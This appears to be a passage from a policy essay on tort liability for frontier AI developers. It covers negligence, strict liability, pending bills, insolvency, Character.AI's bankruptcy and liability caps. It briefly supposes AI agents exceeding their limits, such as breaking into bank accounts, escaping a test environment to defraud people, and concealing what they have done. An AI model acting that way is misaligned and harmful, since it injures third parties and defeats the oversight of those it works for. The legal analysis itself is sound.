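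Judges have a lot of freedom in applying the foreseeability test. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it "nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair or harmful to society.

The policy analyst Dean Ball fears the opposite result. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), he argues that intelligence underlies everything people do, so it is hard to name a misuse of a human-level system that its developer could not have foreseen. The same doctrine could therefore excuse developers too often or too rarely, depending on the judge.

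California has already ruled out one form of the foreseeability argument. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame to them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, included a rule similar to California's in a model bill.

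A developer sued in California can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI for the harm, but it can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, which was always the stronger defense.

### Finding the missing precaution

Even when a harm was foreseeable, the victims have to identify something the developer should have done about it. Weil expects courts to consider only a narrow range of precautions, and compares the situation to a traffic accident. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

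He thinks courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

If he is right, negligence leaves out the decision that matters most for a dismissive developer, which is whether and when to release a system. A known test or safeguard may remove most of the risk from a well-understood danger, but if nobody has a reliable fix, the most effective precaution may be to delay or cancel the release. A court would probably not find a developer negligent if it ran every established test and then released a system it should have held back.

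This is a prediction about how judges will behave, and a legislature could change the result. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that statutes might require developers to evaluate models for autonomous misbehaviour, and to discuss the risks adequately before major decisions about developing or releasing a powerful model. A duty to discuss the risks would at least allow courts to review the release decision. But the duty would be weak if a developer could satisfy it by holding a meeting where everyone dismissed the risks.

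### Whether it is safer not to write warnings down

Two hypothetical developers release equally dangerous agents without a monitoring tool that could have stopped the thefts. One company's safety team had written a memo that estimated a 2% chance of a break-in and recommended the tool. Nobody at the other company was worried, so they wrote nothing about the risk.

The first company's victims can use the memo to show that the harm was foreseeable, that a precaution existed and that the company knew about both. The second company's victims have to hire experts to prove what a reasonable developer would have known. The worried company is therefore easier to sue in practice, even though the objective standard should make both liable.

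Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under negligence, a company may try to minimise its legal exposure rather than the actual risk, for instance by not investigating its models or not recording what it finds. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk does the same without any legal strategy, because it sees nothing to investigate.

The worried company is not always worse off, because if it had read the memo and bought the tool, the memo would be excellent evidence that it took care. A company is most at risk when it records a danger and then ignores it.

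Menlove's case was weak partly because so many people had warned him about the haystack. Outside researchers and evaluators can give future victims similar evidence by sending a dismissive developer detailed warnings, whether or not anyone at the company believes them. This takes little effort and requires no change in the law.

Van der Merwe and colleagues list several options for lawmakers: requiring companies to investigate and document risks, treating such documents as evidence that the company was not negligent, or using strict liability for certain risks. The requirement to investigate is the most useful against a dismissive developer, which won't respond much to a reward for documenting risks it doesn't see. Strict liability removes the penalty for keeping records, because the court no longer considers how careful the company was, but it doesn't give a dismissive developer a new reason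 to look for risks.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

American courts could apply strict liability to AI without a new statute if they decided that developing or releasing a powerful system is an abnormally dangerous activity. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law guide judges, sets out a two-part test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be common.

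Few companies build frontier AI systems, so the second part of the test, that the activity be uncommon, is easy to meet. The first part requires a foreseeable risk of physical harm. The parties would dispute foreseeability again, as they would under negligence, but a judge rather than a jury would decide it. Emptying a bank account may not count as physical harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, especially if systems can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, but they note that courts are generally very reluctant to add activities to that category.

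Opponents of strict liability say that dynamite and wild animals, the usual comparisons, are poor ones for AI. Everyone agrees that those are dangerous, and people had seen the damage before judges made the rules, while experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This explains well why a judge might hesitate to impose strict liability, but it is a less persuasive objection to a statute, because lawmakers can place the cost of an uncertain risk on whoever creates it.

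Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires that reasonable care would not remove the danger, which creates a problem for developers who dismiss misalignment. LeCun called incidents like the Hugging Face hack "totally preventable". A developer that argues this in court has a good defense against strict liability, since ordinary care would have been enough. But it also comes close to admitting negligence, because the incident happened and that care was evidently missing. If it instead argues that nothing could have prevented the incident, it helps the victims show that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

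Courts also typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that they have sold or no longer control. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can claim to have lost control of the model more easily than one that runs it on its own servers and charges for access. The rule might therefore have the odd result of protecting companies that have given up the ability to shut their systems down.

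Product liability law offers another route, although people often overstate how strict it is. It has mostly not applied to software, except where the software is part of a physical product. Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the test for design defects in the American Law Institute's current guidance also weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, which he describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability. An AI system that misbehaves because of how its developer trained it would usually be a design problem, so victims suing under product liability might still have to argue about whether the developer took enough care.

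### What strict liability still leaves to prove

Weil points out that under strict liability, the court does not have to decide the technical question of whether the developer took reasonable care. But victims still have to prove that the developer's system caused their loss.

That can be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Other companies may have customised the model, connected it to tools or sold it to the user, and each can blame the others.

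Strict liability has the advantage of influencing whether a developer releases a system, not just how it tests the system beforehand. Suppose a system would earn its developer $300 million and cause $400 million of expected harm to third parties, even after all the usual tests. A developer that ran those tests would owe nothing under negligence, so it would release the system. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $400 million, so it would cancel the release.

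It would do so only if its estimate of the probability were roughly right. A developer that puts the chance of harm at a tenth of the true figure expects to pay $40 million and goes ahead. In this example, strict liability stops the release only if the developer's estimate is at least three-quarters of the true probability, whereas 40% was enough in the earlier example of a $20 million precaution. Strict liability covers decisions that negligence misses, but this may make a difference only if the developer estimates the risk fairly accurately.

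### Whether tort law should lead or assist

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an important but secondary role. They would use it to fill the gap until regulators set safety requirements, and keep it afterwards as a supplement. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

One of their reasons is that liability works through each company's own assessment of the risk, so the companies that release models most enthusiastically may be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

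Suppose five developers each have a system like the one in the last example, worth $300 million to them and causing $400 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $800 million, $550 million, $400 million, $200 million and $50 million, so their average estimate is correct. Under strict liability, the first three cancel their releases and the other two go ahead. The public then gets two systems whose expected harm exceeds their value to their developers. Those two developers may also gain customers the other three would have served.

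Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want regulators to require certain precautions from every developer of a sufficiently powerful model, whatever the developer thinks of the risk. This addresses the problem directly, because a company can obey a rule it considers pointless.

Weil disagrees and would put liability before regulation. He thinks the main problem is that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them, which liability addresses directly. He adds that a regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how one particular system failed.

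He also argues that rules are good at spreading known safety practices but bad at producing new ones. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to research better methods, while one that only has to meet a standard can stop once it does. This seems right for a developer that worries about misalignment. But a developer that doesn't expect to pay has no reason to do the research, so strict liability loses this advantage in the case that concerns van der Merwe and colleagues.

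For irrational developers, Weil again relies on compulsory insurance, along with legislation that makes the liability rules clear in advance. He calls the result "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, which is a considerable concession. Both sides agree that liability needs a supplement before release when developers are dismissive, but they still disagree about whether insurers or regulators should provide it.

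They also disagree about innovation. AI may bring large benefits that its developers can't charge for, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could stop projects that are worthwhile overall. If the $300 million system would also bring the public $500 million of free benefits, its total benefit of $800 million would exceed the $400 million of harm. Strict liability would still lead its developer to cancel it. Weil would keep the liability and reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In principle, this works if the government can identify which systems deserve the money.

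Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers existing law to new regulations or new liability statutes. He argues that general tort, contract and fraud law can handle AI as it handled earlier technologies, and that legislatures acting early must guess how the technology will develop and often let large companies shape the rules. But existing law develops slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most claims settle without creating a precedent. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible won't learn much from a court decision that arrives several model generations later.

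### Objections from Ball and from advocates of concrete duties

Ball accepts that tort liability will be useful where people and businesses use AI, but he objects to making it the main way of governing the development of frontier systems. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, on which nearly everything else depends. If a fraudster uses the telephone to rob thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He thinks that if AI developers had to pay for everything their customers do with intelligence, they would eventually have to pay for the harms of civilisation.

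This argument is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't apply well to misalignment, because a telephone network doesn't place fraudulent calls on its own. Ball makes nearly the same distinction. He writes that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people, few would dispute that OpenAI could and probably should face liability. The hard cases fall between misuse and misalignment. If a user tells an agent to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, lawyers will argue about whether the user misused it.

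His practical objections are harder to dismiss. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise will create the first real safety standards from whatever odd cases reach them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He thinks any liability rule would amount to strict liability for developers that publish their weights, because a developer can always secure a closed model more tightly than an open one.

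The worry about juries applies mostly to negligence, since under strict liability a jury doesn't set a standard of care. The deep-pocket problem affects both rules, though a statute can reduce it by specifying who pays first. Whether strict liability suits open models depends on one's view of the risk. If publishing the weights does make harm more likely, the purpose of strict liability is to make the developer pay for that harm.

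In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests that AI companies and their customers could divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A reader replied that this misses the main question, since a stranger injured by an AI system has no contract with anyone. Ball's contracts could include compensation for such people, but the companies would set it without their involvement. He also writes that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. His objection is therefore partly that liability would do too little, which is close to the concern about dismissive developers.

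Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously also oppose strict liability. They would prefer to turn good safety practices into specific legal duties and hold developers liable for breaking them. They argue that courts have handled complicated engineering and medical evidence before, and that it is unfair to make a company pay when it did everything anyone could ask. They also think legislators will resist strict liability while experts disagree and governments want to win an AI race.

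An advantage of concrete duties is that a developer can know what the law expects without forming its own view about misalignment. It must run a named evaluation or be liable for any harm that follows. Victims also don't have to search for a missing precaution, because the statute names it. But lawmakers can only name precautions that somebody has already invented, so this approach leaves out the decision to delay or cancel a release unless they include that too.

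Supporters of this approach also suggest reversing the burden of proof, as the law already does for some claims against airlines, so that the developer would have to prove it took proper care. Missing records would then weaken the developer's case, since a company that never investigated a risk would have no evidence to show the court.

Supporters of strict liability often reply that a rule based on fault may in practice mean no liability for smaller harms, because someone who has lost $5,000 can't afford the experts needed to argue about AI safety. Requiring the company to prove it was careful helps, but the victim might still have to pay for experts to answer its evidence. As for fairness, somebody has to bear the loss, and an injured stranger did even less to cause it than a careful developer did.

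### How recent bills and laws make the choice

Recent proposals differ in how much liability depends on the developer's conduct. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, stays close to negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers and deployers, the businesses that put AI systems to use, to prevent foreseeable harm. Sincere disbelief in the risk would presumably not excuse a developer, but the developer could argue that the harm was not foreseeable because reasonable experts saw no danger either.

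The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Plaintiffs could sue a developer over a faulty design, missing warnings, a broken explicit promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Deployers could be liable if they modified or misused a system without authorisation, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court.

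Victims would normally prove a design defect by showing that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that they could also argue that the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could then consider whether anyone should have built the system at all, a question Weil expects courts to avoid under negligence. In some cases the court could infer a defect from the incident itself, which would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside the model. The bill judges warnings by what a reasonably prudent person would do, so the developer's own beliefs would not matter.

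The bill would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary also says that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This might compensate more victims, but it can't make a developer more careful about a system it has already released. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

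In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. For someone injured by a developer that dismissed misalignment risk, the most valuable change would be no longer having to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Making lawsuits cheaper or clearer would also help the victim, but would have little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to be sued.

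A narrower and harsher bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both criminal and civil law, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Criminal law usually depends on what the defendant knew or intended, so a developer's sincere disbelief in the risk could matter more in a prosecution than in a victim's lawsuit. The threat of prison may worry executives more than the threat of damages, but they still have to think an incident is possible for it to deter them.

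Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It comes close to defining liability by misalignment itself. A developer could hardly defend itself by saying that it had not expected an action, since the liability is for unintended actions. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and their reports could give a dismissive developer the kind of warning that Menlove received about his haystack. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

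Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, offers the clearest way to make liability independent of the developer's beliefs. The victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, even if it had taken every known precaution. SB 358 was still a bill when Weil described it in June 2025.

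Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, and many people doubt that AI systems have mental states. The bill lets a jury presume that an AI system had a certain state of mind if the jury would infer it from the same behaviour in a human, unless the developer can rebut this. In the bank case, the court would therefore examine what the agent did rather than what the chief executive thought.

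A possible weakness of the bill is that the developer pays only when the user could not have foreseen the harm. As incidents become better known, even a developer that had always dismissed the danger could argue in court that its users should have foreseen it.

The European Union has come closest to putting a rule into force. Member states must bring its new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

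The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

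Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Under the directive, the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. A dismissive developer could therefore lose the defence because of a published paper that it had read and rejected, even if most experts had rejected the paper too.

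The directive covers a limited range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. A hospital whose records an AI agent had wiped therefore could not claim, and people whose bank accounts the agent had emptied would probably have to rely on some other law because their loss is purely financial.

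## Making sure the developer can pay

A company that owns $1 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages, even if a court orders it to. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages a court could award. Its victims receive only part of what they are owed, and it has less reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it has.

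### How limited assets weaken the incentive

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added limited assets to the standard accident model. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes it liable for $30,000. If its assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, then under strict liability it chooses the level of care, x, that minimises

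x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)h. (This assumes that the injurer cares only about its average outcome.) It stops adding care once another dollar of care would save less than a dollar of its own expected losses, even if that dollar would save its victims much more. An injurer with very few assets takes no care at all. Care then rises with assets, but falls short of the best level as long as assets are below the harm.

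Under negligence, an injurer who meets the legal standard, x*, owes nothing, so it compares the cost of complying with the cost of its best careless option. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give the level of assets, A, at which the two are equal:

x* = x̃(A) + p(x̃(A))A.

Here x̃(A) is the care that an injurer with assets A would take under strict liability. An injurer whose assets exceed the threshold complies, and one with less is careless. The threshold is always lower than the harm because compliance removes the injurer's whole expected payment, not just part of it.

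In the $10 billion example, a $20 million precaution cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the developer knows these figures. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 0.5% of the amount it has at stake, so the precaution is worthwhile only if that amount is at least $4 billion. Under negligence, the precaution saves it the full 1%, so $2 billion is enough.

Limited assets also affect the decision to release a system. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. In the AI example, a developer with $1 billion in assets that skips the precaution expects to pay $10 million in damages, although the expected harm is $100 million. It would therefore release a system that earned it only $30 million, even under strict liability.

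### When the developer also doubts the risk

A developer's expected payment is the probability it assigns to the harm multiplied by the amount it can lose, so disbelief and a lack of assets compound each other. If the developer believes the probability is a tenth of its true value, the thresholds rise to $40 billion under strict liability and $20 billion under negligence. Both exceed the $10 billion harm, which is the most that compensatory damages could reach, so this developer would skip the precaution however rich it was.

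| Believed probability without the precaution | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.8% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.5% | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.4% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.2% | No amount is enough | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Limited assets and an underestimate of the risk can together lead a developer to skip a precaution it would take if it had only one of these weaknesses. Under strict liability, a developer with $10 billion that estimates half the true probability of harm expects the precaution to save it $25 million, so it pays the $20 million. A developer with $5 billion and correct beliefs also expects to save $25 million, so it pays too. But a developer with $5 billion that estimates half the true probability expects to save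 only $12.5 million, so it skips the precaution.

More assets or insurance can therefore rescue the incentive for a mildly sceptical developer. They do nothing for one in the bottom row.

### Whether negligence copes better with insolvency

Economists long agreed with Shavell that insolvency does less damage to incentives under negligence than under strict liability. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) argues that this conclusion depends on ignoring causation. A careless injurer, like the stadium owner with the 9-foot fence, can escape liability for accidents that proper care would not have prevented. If courts apply this rule to the AI example, the precaution saves the developer 0.5% of its assets under negligence too, and the threshold returns to $4 billion, the same as under strict liability.

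They find that the comparison also depends on whether a precaution makes accidents less likely or less severe. Suppose a $20 million shutdown tool leaves the chance of an incident at 1% but limits the harm to $5 billion. Under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion gains nothing from the tool, because an incident would bankrupt it either way. The tool becomes worthwhile only if the developer has at least $7 billion. Under negligence, a developer that carelessly went without the tool would owe the extra $5 billion in harm, so even a developer with $2 billion would buy it. Negligence therefore keeps its advantage for tools that limit the harm from an incident, but can lose it for tests that make an incident less likely.

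Spending on care also leaves a company with less money to pay victims. Miceli and Segerson, building on work by the economist T. Randolph Beard, show that if an accident would bankrupt a company, a dollar of care seems to cost it only 1 − p dollars, where p is the probability of an accident. If accidents are likely, this discount can lead the company to spend too much on care. At a 1% risk, the discount is one cent on the dollar, and a developer who puts the risk at 0.001% sees almost no discount.

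Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan treat insolvency separately from what they call the disappearing defendant, an injurer whom victims can't identify, don't sue or can't link to their loss. AI developers may often fit this description. If victims could trace only half of incidents to the developer, it would need to have $8 billion at stake, rather than $4 billion, to take the original precaution under strict liability.

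### How companies put assets out of reach

A company has some control over how much it can lose. Its owners can invest little of their own money and pay out profits as they arrive, so the company never holds much. They can also put a risky product in a subsidiary, a separate company whose debts the parent normally doesn't have to pay.

Borrowing can also reduce the assets available to victims. Suppose an AI developer owns $6 billion of chips and data centres, borrows $5 billion against them and distributes the money to its shareholders. After an accident, the lender has first claim on the chips and data centres, leaving $1 billion for the victims. That is too little at stake for a developer with correct beliefs to buy the $20 million precaution under either rule, whereas the original $6 billion was enough under both.

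The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier analysed this practice in 2008 under the name strategic judgment-proofing. In their model, an entrepreneur finances a business that might injure third parties. Secured debt shields the assets from the victims because it ranks ahead of their claims. The entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society because the victims bear part of the loss.

Courts sometimes resist a company's attempts to limit its liability through a subsidiary. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for claims that its talc products caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had promised it enough money to pay the claims, so a subsidiary with weaker backing might have been allowed to stay in bankruptcy.

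A company with almost no assets may not face a lawsuit at all. Miceli and Segerson show that victims won't sue if the assets left after the company pays its own legal costs wouldn't cover the victims' legal costs, and that a company poor enough to be safe from lawsuits takes no precautions.

A developer that dismisses misalignment risk doesn't expect misalignment claims, so it has no reason to shield its assets from them. Deliberate judgment-proofing is a greater danger with developers that take the risk seriously and don't want to pay for it. But a dismissive developer may still rent its chips, borrow heavily or use subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons, leaving its victims just as little to collect.

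### Which developers have enough to lose

A large AI laboratory's shareholders may have tens of billions of dollars at stake, so for a $10 billion harm, the main problem is likely to be the laboratory's beliefs about the risk rather than its assets. But much of that value is expected profits, which a serious accident could destroy. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that a bankrupt company's own code and data may be bound up with licensed components and outside infrastructure. This makes it hard to tell which assets are available to creditors. Shareholders might therefore lose far more than victims could collect, which would help deterrence more than compensation.

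A start-up with $200 million has too little to lose to justify the precaution, even if it judges the risk correctly. The precaution costs $20 million but would reduce the start-up's expected payments by only $1 million under strict liability and at most $2 million under negligence.

Some developers that publish their models' weights, such as Meta, could pay a large award, but a small research group could not. None of them can recall the weights after an accident, and victims may struggle to discover whose model an attacker has modified. Even a publisher that can pay may therefore be a "disappearing defendant", one that victims can't identify and sue.

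A foreign developer may be judgment-proof abroad even if it is rich at home. An American court can reach the developer's property in the United States, but needs a foreign court's help to reach the rest. A developer with $50 billion at home and $500 million in the United States therefore has only $500 million at stake in an American lawsuit, unless it fears losing access to American customers. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent, but that would not give victims any more money to collect.

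### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the start-up behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, is a recent example of a small developer facing serious injury claims. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using the service, sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents injured people, a judge dismissed the claims against Alphabet in May 2025 but let the rest continue. The judge treated the app as a product but did not decide whether anyone was liable.

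More families sued. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the evidence does not show that they caused it. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, and by August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Its revenue had peaked at $5.3 million a month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed its failure on high development costs.

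On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

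Injured users can't expect to pursue the new owner for past harms. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so claimants must seek payment from the proceeds. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on their collateral. Bankruptcy costs and certain priority debts, such as recent wages, also come ahead of ordinary claims. Injury victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed.

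Character.AI estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). To illustrate with invented figures, if $40 million remained to pay $80 million of unsecured claims, each creditor would receive 50 cents on the dollar. A further $120 million injury award would cut that to 20 cents. The real payout is unknown, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the company would treat the lawsuits. Any liability insurance could also change the payout.

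People who were hurt but have not yet sued may do worse. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company says its users are not creditors and has proposed telling them about the case through blog posts and links in the app rather than by mail. A former user with a valid claim could easily miss the filing deadline.

In 2024, before the company ran short of money, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired its founders. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls this a unique route to acquiring the company. The deal came before Garcia's lawsuit, and there is no public evidence that anyone meant it to keep money from victims. But it shows how a start-up's most valuable people and technology can move to a richer company while most of the legal responsibility stays with the start-up.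 Garcia avoided part of this problem by also suing Google and the founders.

### Legal limits on what a company must pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that the law can make a solvent company judgment-proof by limiting what it has to pay. Such a cap affects care the same way a lack of assets does. With a cap of $1 billion, even a very rich developer with correct beliefs would expect the $20 million precaution to save it only $5 million under strict liability.

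The best-known American cap is for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute to a second layer, whoever was at fault. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge, payable in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion.

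The industry owes nothing above that total. The Act commits Congress to consider what else is needed to compensate victims, which could include public money, but sets none aside. If an accident caused $50 billion of harm, victims would therefore depend on a decision by Congress for the remaining $34 billion.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes something similar for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable for those events, and developers would have to carry insurance up to a cap.

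Trout's best argument is that insolvency already limits what victims can collect. A liability cap set well above what developers could pay themselves, with insurance behind it, would increase the money available. Character.AI's creditors have to share proceeds of around $50 million, so a badly injured victim would be much better off with a $1 billion cap backed by $1 billion of insurance than with an unlimited claim against such a company. Insurers are also more willing to cover a loss with a known maximum, and Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without one. A known maximum benefits investors too.

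Capping liability leaves developers with no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. If the cap is $10 billion, a developer pays the same for a $10 billion accident as for a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to buy a tool that would stop the first from becoming the second. Trout replies that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably reduce activity rather than increase care. This argument is weak for misalignment, because reducing activity may be the most effective precaution.

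A liability cap hardly affects a developer that puts the risk near zero, since it never expected to pay. A cap does affect developers that underestimate the risk less severely. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay $10 billion and puts the risk at half its true probability would take the $20 million precaution without a cap, but not with a cap of $5 billion.

The second layer of Price-Anderson also gives every operator a stake in its competitors' safety. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the board and the federal regulator, which led to both executives being fired. A shared layer for AI would give worried developers a similar reason to press a dismissive one to be careful.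 But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Ten developers would have to contribute $1.5 billion each to raise $15 billion, and some might not have the money.

American law on oil spills treats careless companies more harshly. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well pays all the clean-up costs, but the Act caps its liability for other damages. The cap was $75 million in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP. The cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP waived the cap, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion.

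Lawmakers could copy this exception for AI, so that a developer who ignored specific warnings would lose its liability cap. Victims would then receive more if the developer had money to pay them beyond the capped amount. The exception would also encourage cautious developers to take warnings seriously, but a developer who expects no accident would have little reason to worry about losing the cap.

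### Proposed shields for AI developers

Some bills would go further and protect developers from certain claims altogether. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems extra protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Ball has similarly proposed exempting certified developers from tort liability when other people misuse their models.

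Offering protection from lawsuits in exchange for outside testing might influence a dismissive developer more than the threat of misalignment claims does. Even a company that sees no danger from misalignment knows that customers sue over ordinary injuries, so it might accept testing to avoid those lawsuits. If the tests covered misalignment, the company would be taking a precaution it considered pointless. The benefit depends on the quality of the tests, because weak ones would protect the developer and deprive victims of their claims without improving safety.

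The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and would remain liable for recklessness. The bill relies on the professional to check the system's work. It is reasonable to expect a lawyer to catch a wrong citation in a brief, but much less reasonable to expect a professional to catch errors by an agent that conceals what it has done.

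A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for very large harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield could excuse the developer from paying anything, whereas a liability cap would still make it pay up to the cap.

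A developer who put the chance of such harms at zero would gain nothing from the Illinois shield, so a company that lobbies for one probably thinks they could happen. It might fear a mistaken verdict rather than a catastrophe, but either fear would give it a reason to respond to liability, and the shield would weaken that reason.

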